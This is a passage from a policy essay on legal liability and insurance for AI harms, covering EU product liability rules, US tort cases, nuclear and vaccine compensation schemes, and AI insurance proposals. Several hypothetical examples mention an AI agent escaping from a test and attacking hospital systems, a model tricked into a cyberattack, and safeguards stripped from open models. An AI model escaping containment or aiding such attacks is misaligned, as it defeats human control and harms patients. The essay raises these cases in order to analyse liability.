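A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence clearly, for example by summarizing how the model performed on drug questions instead of handing over millions of lines of logs. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Belgian government has acknowledged that this goes further than its existing rules.

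In some situations, the court must presume part of the victim's case unless the company disproves it:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in normal use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
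| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The recitals give the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The victim doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand, but must still show that the defect or causal link is likely. The six wrong answers in 200 tests would probably not be enough without some evidence of what the chatbot told the patient.

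Two earlier European rulings, which Mondaq describes as background to the new rules, suggest how courts may apply those rules. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even if nobody had shown that the individual device was faulty. In 2017 it allowed courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, despite a lack of scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling suits AI well because all copies of a model version are identical, so tests on one are evidence about the rest.

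### Who can be sued

The patient could probably sue all three companies. The software firm made the chatbot, and the developer made a component of it, so the developer is liable if the model was defective. The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the chatbot. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If they can't identify anyone to sue in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name a responsible company or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

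An outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a customer tricks a model into attacking a hospital and a patient dies, the patient's family could claim their full loss from the developer, provided weak safeguards made the model defective. The hospital could not claim for its own losses because it is an organisation.

A clinic that merely uses another company's diagnostic software isn't liable under the directive. A misdiagnosed patient who wants to sue the clinic has to rely on national law, which usually means proving negligence.

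The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes such a program isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for harm caused by the program's defects. A business that gives software away in exchange for personal data usually doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the exchange is usually a commercial activity.

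### Progress in the member states

Many countries were going to miss the deadline. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps, and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

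If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, victims there normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can, and victims may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The finished laws will also differ. Covington's (2025) survey, updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the development risk defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a victim of an unforeseeable AI failure could win compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption. Courts may have to decide whether this is allowed, because the directive doesn't expressly permit it.

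### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under national negligence rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved a company was at fault, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The proposal covered deployers as well as developers, and any kind of loss that national law compensates.

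In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the proposal unnecessary. The Commission was also trying to reduce the burden of digital regulation on European companies.

The withdrawal leaves a gap for everyone the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. A job applicant rejected by biased screening software has suffered discrimination rather than an injury, and has to prove the employer's or developer's fault without any of the new presumptions. A company that loses a month's work to a rogue AI agent is in the same position. The gap also includes harm from models still in testing, because a manufacturer isn't liable under the directive for a product it hasn't put on the market or into service.

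Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring the rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability already covers an exploding charger, so the job applicant's case is a better argument for a new law. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* and notes that recent incidents have drawn attention to harm done during testing.

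### *Benavides v. Tesla*

After a victim proves the case, a court may have to divide the damages. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

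In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the loss to Angulo and the Benavides family at $129 million. It held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages:

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the $129 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |
| Total | $86.4 million | $242.6 million |

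Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's. Under the new European directive, Tesla would owe the victims the whole $129 million if the car was defective, and could then try to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive provides no punitive damages, so Tesla would still owe much less than it did in Florida.

Tesla appealed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million, which would reduce Tesla's total damages to about $170 million. If the court used the full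 $129 million in compensation instead, the limit would be $387 million and the punitive award could stand.

The case also shows why logs matter. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it couldn't find key data from the crash. A specialist the lawyers hired recovered the data from the car's computer. The data showed that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash.

### Dividing damages along the AI chain

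Suppose the pharmacy patient's loss is €1 million, and a court finds the developer 20% responsible, the software firm 50% and the pharmacy 30%. Under *joint and several liability*, the European rule, she can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. Under Florida's approach, she must collect each company's share from that company, so if the software firm is bankrupt, she loses €500,000. The European rule is better for her and gives each company a reason to choose reliable partners, but it can be harsh on a rich company that was only slightly at fault.

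Each company's share of the damages should depend on what it could control. If the model confused the two medicines in ordinary tests, most of the responsibility belongs to the developer. If the software firm deleted an instruction to refer such questions to a pharmacist, it should pay more. The pharmacy's share depends on whether it kept its list of medicines up to date. The patient may bear part of the loss if she carelessly ignored a clear instruction to call a doctor. Courts can make these judgements only if they know who made each change.

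Companies can also divide the risk in advance by contract. This works well if the company best able to reduce the risk accepts it, but a large developer may push the risk onto a small customer that can't negotiate. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent. The directive forbids contracts that limit what a manufacturer owes victims, but it doesn't cover lost money.

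Contracts between companies remain valid. The directive expressly lets a small software maker and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from the software maker for a defective component. The victim can still sue either of them.

### When nobody can identify the model

Sometimes a victim knows that AI was involved but not which model. A California drug case offers one possible solution. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone meant to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, often using an identical formula, and most of the daughters could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken.

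In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken DES during pregnancy sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the plaintiff's mother took. A company with 20% of sales would pay too much in some cases and too little in others, but over hundreds of cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

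This works because the pills were equally dangerous. AI models are not, as an example with invented figures shows. A criminal uses an unidentified model to write software that does $10 million of damage. Three models could have written it, and in tests they comply with such requests at different rates:

| Model | Share of use | Requests it complies with | Payment by market share | Payment adjusted for compliance |
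|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | $6 million | $2.5 million |
| B | 30% | 2% | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| C | 10% | 12% | $1 million | $5 million |

Dividing the damages by market share makes the developer with the best safeguards pay the most. Multiplying each model's share of use by its compliance rate, as in the last column, is fairer and rewards good safeguards. But this method requires comparable tests of the versions available at the time, and nobody can count how often people use an open-weight model on their own computers. With a single large attack, there are also no other cases to even out overpayments and underpayments.

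Market-share liability could therefore work, at most, for frequent and similar harms, such as fraud with cloned voices. For a major cyberattack, it would be better to find out which model was used. A court could order developers to search their logs for the malicious code, which might identify the model if its developer hosted it. If nobody can be held liable, the directive allows member states to compensate injured people from a fund, preferably one that doesn't use public money.

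### Modified open-weight models

Damages are hardest to divide when a developer publishes a model's weights and someone else changes them. Suppose a small company retrains an open model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then sells the new version. A criminal uses that version to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

Under the directive, a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it. The original developer would argue that its model was safe until someone else changed it. The patient's family could reply that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. In 2023 researchers stripped most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, so a developer can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee such changes.

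American law doesn't automatically excuse the original maker of a modified product either. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

The original developer might also claim the open-source exemption. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Many developers publish weights without the code and data needed to train the model, and some restrict how the model may be used. Companies often publish models to attract customers for paid services, which looks like commercial activity. The exemption is therefore doubtful for many commercial open-weight models, though a university would have a stronger claim to it.

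A fair way to divide the damages would be by where the dangerous ability came from. An evaluator could switch off the original model's refusals, then have it and the retrained version attack the same test network. If the original succeeds in eight attempts out of ten and the retrained version in nine, the ability was mostly there when the developer published the model, and the developer should share the damages. If the original never succeeds, the company that retrained it should pay all the damages.

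Developers would object that this could end the open publication of models, which helps researchers and small companies. The objection is strongest under joint and several liability, because the original developer could have to pay all the damages if the company that modified the model is anonymous or unable to pay. A legislature could limit the original developer's liability to its own share of the damages, and impose it only for models that tests show can cause severe harm.

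### The records a law would have to require

None of these divisions is possible without evidence, and a presumption based on missing logs helps only if the law required the company to keep them. Under the recitals to the Product Liability Directive, a product without required logging is presumed defective, which would cover a high-risk system that breaks the AI Act's logging rule. But for uses such as hiring, that rule doesn't apply until December 2027, and an ordinary pharmacy chatbot may never count as high-risk. The Act generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but victims have three years to sue.

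The logs and preserved models that accident investigators need would also help courts. But many lawsuits will concern harm too ordinary for an investigation, so a workable law would require companies routinely to keep:

- the user's request, the system's answer and any actions it took, with the time of each;
- the exact model version, instructions, settings and outside information behind the answer;
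- a history of updates and changes to safeguards, showing which company made each one;
- test results and reports of similar failures;
- an archived copy of each model version.

Each company would keep the records for its own part of the system, linked by a shared reference number. If a system can cause serious injury, the companies should keep its records for at least three years, and longer once someone reports harm.

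Storing every conversation for that long would create a serious privacy risk, especially when people ask about their health. The pharmacy could instead give the customer a digitally signed copy of the conversation and keep only a short code that proves the copy is genuine. The customer could then prove what the chatbot told her without the pharmacy storing her medical questions. This wouldn't work for an agent that attacks a stranger, because the victim never had a conversation to save, so a court would still depend on the developer's logs.

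## Making sure damages can be paid

A court can award millions of dollars to the family of a patient who died in an attack on a hospital, but the family will get little of it if the developer is bankrupt. A company that couldn't pay the damages a court might award is *judgment-proof*. Its victims go uncompensated and, as in Shavell's model, it takes too little care.

### A $10 billion company and a trillion-dollar loss

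Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, a hundredth of the expected harm.

Now suppose that a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the risk. It would prevent an average of $500 million in harm a year but save the developer only $5 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would leave it out. Strict liability wouldn't change that, because no liability rule can make a company pay more than it has.

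Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that one company can insure against. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors gave them more money after the disaster. Both have since raised money at much higher valuations, but a valuation isn't cash and could collapse if the company were to blame for a catastrophe.

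Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance business that would gain from compulsory cover. AIUC did not fund the research.

### What each remedy adds

A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. A $50 billion minimum would raise the developer's expected loss in the example to $50 million, which is still only a twentieth of the expected harm. It would also shut out nearly every new company.

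Compulsory insurance is less of a burden on a small company, because the company pays a yearly premium instead of setting aside the full sum. In the example, a $20 billion policy would cost at least $20 million a year. The government could cover damage beyond what insurers can offer and charge the developer for the risk.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost per year | Saving from halving the risk |
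|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10 million | $5 million |
| Liability and $20 billion of insurance | $30 million | $15 million |
| The same, with a government charge for the other $970 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

Only the government charge makes the $100 million safeguard worth buying. Even then, the insurer and the government must notice the safeguard and lower their prices. If they charged everyone the same, the developer might take less care than before because someone else would pay for the damage, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

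An industry can also form a pool, to which every company contributes after any one of them has an accident. This raises more money than a single company has and gives competitors a reason to watch each other. The American nuclear industry combines a pool with compulsory insurance and a cap on liability.

### How the United States insures nuclear reactors

In the 1950s, electricity companies and equipment makers were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It required $60 million of private insurance for each large reactor, added a federal guarantee of $500 million, and capped liability at the total.

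In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal guarantee with money from reactor owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, reported to Congress in 2021 that the guarantee for large reactors had effectively ended in 1982. By then, an accident would have obliged owners to pay up to $5 million for each of 80 reactors. Together with $160 million of insurance, those payments would have reached the original cap.

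The amounts are now much larger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for July 2025:

| Source of money | Maximum for one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance policy | $500 million | Private insurers |
| Industry pool | About $15 billion | 95 reactors, up to $158 million each |
| Pool surcharge | About $750 million | The same reactors, up to $7.9 million each |
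| Further relief | No set amount | Congress decides |

The total is about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay nothing into the pool until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years, and victims of a very large accident might have to wait. Congress has extended the system for new reactors until the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

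The Act *channels* claims to the reactor's operator. If a faulty valve releases radiation, victims can claim from the operator without working out whether the valve's maker, the installer or the operator was at fault. The operator's cover also protects the suppliers. A similar rule would spare the pharmacy patient a dispute among three companies, but it would also give the suppliers less reason to be careful.

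Since 1966 the Act has also had a *waiver of defences*. If the Commission declares a severe release an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator can't argue that it took reasonable care. Victims only have to prove their injury or property damage, its cost, and its link to the radioactive material. That link can still be very hard to prove for a cancer that appears twenty years later.

### Payments after Three Mile Island

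On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurers were ready to pay their living expenses. The insurers asked families to return any unused money, and got back several thousand dollars. They also covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

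The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defences did not apply.

The system got money to evacuees quickly, but it did not avoid long and expensive litigation. Private insurance was enough to cover all the claims from the accident, and no accident has yet drawn on the industry pool. Cleaning up the reactor cost far more than the claims, about $973 million, and the Commission now requires each site to carry $1.06 billion of separate insurance for cleanup.

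### The insurers' pool and INPO

One company, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability policies on behalf of a group of insurers. The average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its policy in 2025. The company employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants, much as Hartford Steam Boiler inspected boilers, and charges more where they find problems. Trout cites evidence that its ratings of plants broadly agree with other inspectors' findings.

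Insurers may also have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they were allowing for serious core damage about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This comparison makes the insurers' judgment look slightly better than it was, because their premiums also include a margin for uncertainty and profit.

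After Three Mile Island, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. INPO gives its ratings to the companies in confidence. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a *mutual* insurer that the electricity companies own, covers damage to the plants and requires its members to belong to INPO.

INPO's influence became clear in the late 1980s, after regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO had repeatedly warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. It finally took its warnings to the company's board and the Commission, and the top executives lost their jobs.

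American reactors have not had another accident like Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably helped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules, and operators gained experience.

The nuclear companies had reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Most also sold electricity in separate areas, so they did not compete for customers. An accident at one AI developer could likewise damage the others' reputations, but AI developers compete fiercely and would be reluctant to let a rival inspect them. The Frontier Model Forum lets them share information but does not inspect them as INPO inspects nuclear plants.

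### Whether the nuclear cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan released radiation from three reactors. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and calculates that American reactor owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three reactors.

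Supporters answer that the Act gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that the government has earned a modest profit from the system. But free protection benefits whoever receives it, even if nobody ever makes a claim.

To illustrate with an invented probability, suppose each reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage. About $84 billion of that would be above the cap, so the cap saves the owner an average of $840,000 a year, not much less than the average premium for a site with one reactor. If the true chance is one in a million, the cap saves $84,000 a year.

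So the cap is a subsidy, but its size depends on a probability that nobody knows well. The cap reduces victims' compensation by less than it seems to, because no reactor owner could pay $100 billion anyway. The pool gives victims access to more money than most owners could raise alone.

European countries rely more on public money. The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

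### The vaccine injury programme

The United States compensates people injured by vaccines from a no-fault fund. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several makers out of the market, and health officials feared shortages. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the compensation programme it created opened two years later.

An injured person files a claim against the federal government, not the vaccine's maker. Officials called special masters decide the claim. They presume that the vaccine caused any injury that fits an official table, such as a severe allergic reaction that began within four hours of vaccination. People with other injuries can still claim, but they have to prove the cause. Most injured people must go through the programme before they can sue a maker.

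The US vaccine injury compensation programme is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The programme pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Congress set those limits in 1986 and has not raised them for inflation. By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people. It also pays claimants' lawyers for reasonable claims that fail.

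The law gave special masters 240 days to decide a claim, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims since 1999 had taken several years. Many claims involve injuries outside the table, so both sides hire medical experts, and the law allows only eight special masters. A fund that removes the need to prove fault can still leave long disputes over causation.

A fund can also offer limited compensation. COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate programme that pays nothing for pain and suffering and normally requires people to file a claim within a year. By 2025 it had compensated only a few dozen of more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims.

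A similar fund for AI could pay patients hurt in a cyberattack when nobody can identify the model involved. But it would do little to prevent attacks, because careful and careless developers would pay the same flat tax. Vaccine safety depends mostly on the FDA rather than on the vaccine fund. Trout makes the same criticism of the US oil spill fund, which relies on a fixed tax per barrel, and thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

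### Trout's proposal for AI catastrophes

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear system to AI. The adapted system would cover only "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of weapon involved or the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI agent that escaped from a test and shut down a region's hospitals would probably qualify.

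For these events, the developer's liability would have three features:

- It would be strict, because the developer can usually do most to prevent the harm, especially as models act with less human direction.
- It would be exclusive, so victims would claim only from the developer and insurers wouldn't have to cover several companies for the same accident.
- It would be limited, because nobody could afford to insure an unlimited loss.

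Developers would have to buy insurance. Trout argues that this would also correct for overconfidence, because the company that builds a powerful model fastest may be the one that most underestimates its dangers. Through its premiums, that company would pay now for the risk of a disaster it doesn't expect.

Trout suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer that paid for its full share of a $200 billion cap would save $100 million a year by halving the risk, just enough to pay for the safeguard. But private insurers can't offer close to $200 billion in coverage, so most of that incentive would have to come from the government.

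Exclusive liability is the weakest part of the proposal. A deployer that removed a model's safeguards could cause a catastrophe and owe the victims nothing. The law could let the developer recover money from such a deployer afterwards, and victims would still need to claim only from the developer.

### When insurers act as regulators

Insurers sometimes prevent harm as well as pay for it. American car insurers funded an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. But an insurer can also save money by helping a customer avoid blame. Trout cites research showing that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about security failures hidden.

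Trout concludes that insurers are most likely to prevent harm when possible losses are too large for them to wait for claims and then adjust their prices. An insurer should also have a few big customers, so that inspecting each one is worthwhile. It should specialise in the risk and face little competition, because rivals could otherwise use its safety research for free. Strict liability helps too, because hiding evidence of carelessness doesn't reduce the damages owed.

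Given these conditions, Trout recommends a narrow requirement. A few frontier developers would each have to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has little reason to challenge the parent's decisions. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual insurer and lend it engineers. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to form a pool.

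Trout thinks that requiring many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of insurance would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount insured, compared with about 0.2% for a nuclear site with one reactor. Trout expects most insurers would refuse to cover more than roughly $500 million.

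A $2 billion policy would also cover only a tiny fraction of a trillion-dollar loss. If such a loss had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the policy's expected cost would be only $2 million a year, so a premium based purely on the odds would barely affect a developer's decisions. Inspections and the insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more. An insurer that refused to cover a developer until the developer had sealed its test network could achieve more than one that offered a small discount for doing so.

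### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

Many businesses already had some insurance for AI without knowing it. A general policy might pay when an AI system injured someone because it didn't exclude AI. In late 2025, Trout reported that brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright claims. Those policies might not cover catastrophes, because they usually excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

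Insurers then began adding explicit AI exclusions to their policy wording. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

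The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. An exclusion may lead a careful company to buy better cover, but a company that doesn't read its renewal papers could lose its cover for AI claims without noticing.

Other insurers saw a new market. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the policy began and fell to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting losses. It might not have paid for Air Canada's mistake, because a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when its overall accuracy hasn't fallen.

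AIUC, Trout's employer, launched in July 2025 and combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data handling, accountability and effects on society. Independent auditors check a company's controls, and testers attack its agent to see whether it leaks data or gives harmful answers. A certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months. A company that passes can buy up to $50 million of insurance against its agents' mistakes. In February 2026 the voice software company ElevenLabs announced that it had insured its agents this way.

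As with boilers, an insurer that pays for failures has reason to want careful tests. But it also needs customers to pass those tests so that it can sell them insurance. The scheme is too new for its claims record to show whether certified agents cause less harm.

AIUC-1 is also aimed mainly at businesses whose agents might harm their own customers. Trout finds that insurance adds least in these cases, because a business that sells a bad product already loses customers. AIUC-1 would do little about a model escaping during a frontier developer's tests.

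### Pricing a risk without a loss record

Insurers set most prices from past claims, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on long-standing criteria for what insurers can cover, including that losses are accidental, the maximum loss is limited and the premium is affordable. A trillion-dollar AI disaster fails at least the last two criteria unless a law caps the payment.

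Trout replies that nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from but still priced the risk reasonably well by studying how a reactor could fail. An AI insurer could likewise study how agents escape and refuse to cover a developer that lacked basic controls. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size would make the developer pay more as it did more risky work.

Insurers have a much worse record with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then stopped offering terrorism cover or raised its price. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout points out that governments hadn't foreseen the attacks either, but businesses are still left without cover when insurers withdraw it.

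AI risk looks harder for insurers to price than nuclear risk because reactors run for decades, while a developer may replace its best model several times during a one-year policy. An insurer could require notice of every new model and set a new premium each time, but it would need tests good enough to show whether the new model was more dangerous.

### One failure at thousands of companies

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each against mistakes by AI agents, and expects 1% of them to claim the full amount in a year. It collects $120 million in premiums and pays out about $100 million. If all the agents run on the same model and a bad update makes them all fail, the insurer owes $10 billion.

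Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a $400 million loss at one company, but not the losses if an AI provider's mistake hit many companies at once.

Cyber insurance offers some reassurance that insurers can cover large losses. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. In 2024, a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, but premiums did not rise much. However, cyber insurers stay profitable partly by limiting or excluding coverage for catastrophes, so their record is little evidence of whether they could pay for one.

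Capping the total payout for one event would keep an AI insurer solvent but leave some customers and victims unpaid. A nuclear-style pool would spread the loss more widely, but 95 reactors share the nuclear pool, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, and an accident that destroyed confidence in AI could leave all six short of money at once.

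### Damage that only a government could cover

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, proposes that the government insure AI risks that nobody else can and charge each developer a fee according to its risk. Some of the fees would go back to the industry for safety research. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because developers would know the price of a risk in advance and face fewer lawsuits.

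The government would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the true chance in the trillion-dollar example were one in 1,000 but the government estimated one in 10,000, it would charge a tenth of the right amount, and the developer would again leave out the safeguard. Developers would also lobby for low charges. The federal flood insurance programme has long charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt.

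A government could start with a simple minimum charge based on computing power and raise it for developers that failed inspections. That would be cruder than Trout's proposal, but it would be harder to argue for a lower charge. The government also shouldn't promise unconditionally to pay all damages above what private insurance covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests requiring security measures and disclosure in exchange for public backing. Those conditions would be much easier to negotiate before an accident than after one.

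## Connecting test results to liability, and federal rules to state law

A government can reward developers for passing safety tests by insuring their largest losses or by protecting them from lawsuits. Protection from lawsuits costs taxpayers nothing but may leave victims unpaid.

Suppose a customer tricks a model into shutting down a hospital's computers, and a patient's family sues the developer for negligence. Six months earlier, an independent tester had checked the model's filters and passed them. The law could give that pass one of four effects:

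| Effect of the pass | What happens to the family's claim |
|---|---|
| None | The court decides the case as if nobody had run the test |
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the pass with the other evidence |
| Presumption of care | The family loses unless it shows, for example, that the test was inadequate or the developer hid something |
| Full safe harbour | The family loses even if it can prove carelessness |

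American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care. Texas goes further and presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the danger in question. From 1996 to 2024, Michigan came close to a full safe harbour by protecting makers of FDA-approved drugs from nearly all product liability claims.

Breaking a safety rule can count as negligence in itself, which lawyers call *negligence per se*. If the law required developers to seal their test networks, and an agent escaped from an unsealed one and attacked the hospital, the family wouldn't have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done. It would still have to prove that the unsealed network caused the patient's death. Negligence per se also applies only to the kind of harm that the law was meant to prevent, so filing an annual report late wouldn't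 in itself make the developer negligent.

A failed test can be powerful evidence even if no law required the test. A developer that releases a model after its filters fail in testing can hardly claim that it didn't foresee an attack. But the risk of creating such evidence gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against testing. Legislators can remove that reason by making the most important tests compulsory.

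### *Riegel* and *Wyeth*

Two US Supreme Court cases show how much the effect of a government approval can vary. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The doctor inflated the balloon beyond its rated pressure and it burst, so Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

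The plaintiffs lost in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The catheter had been through the FDA's strictest review for medical devices, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. A 1976 federal law stops states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a damages award under state law would impose such a requirement. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's rules.

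Most devices don't get this protection, because they reach the market through a quicker review that mainly compares them with older devices. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices that way and gave full approval to 32.

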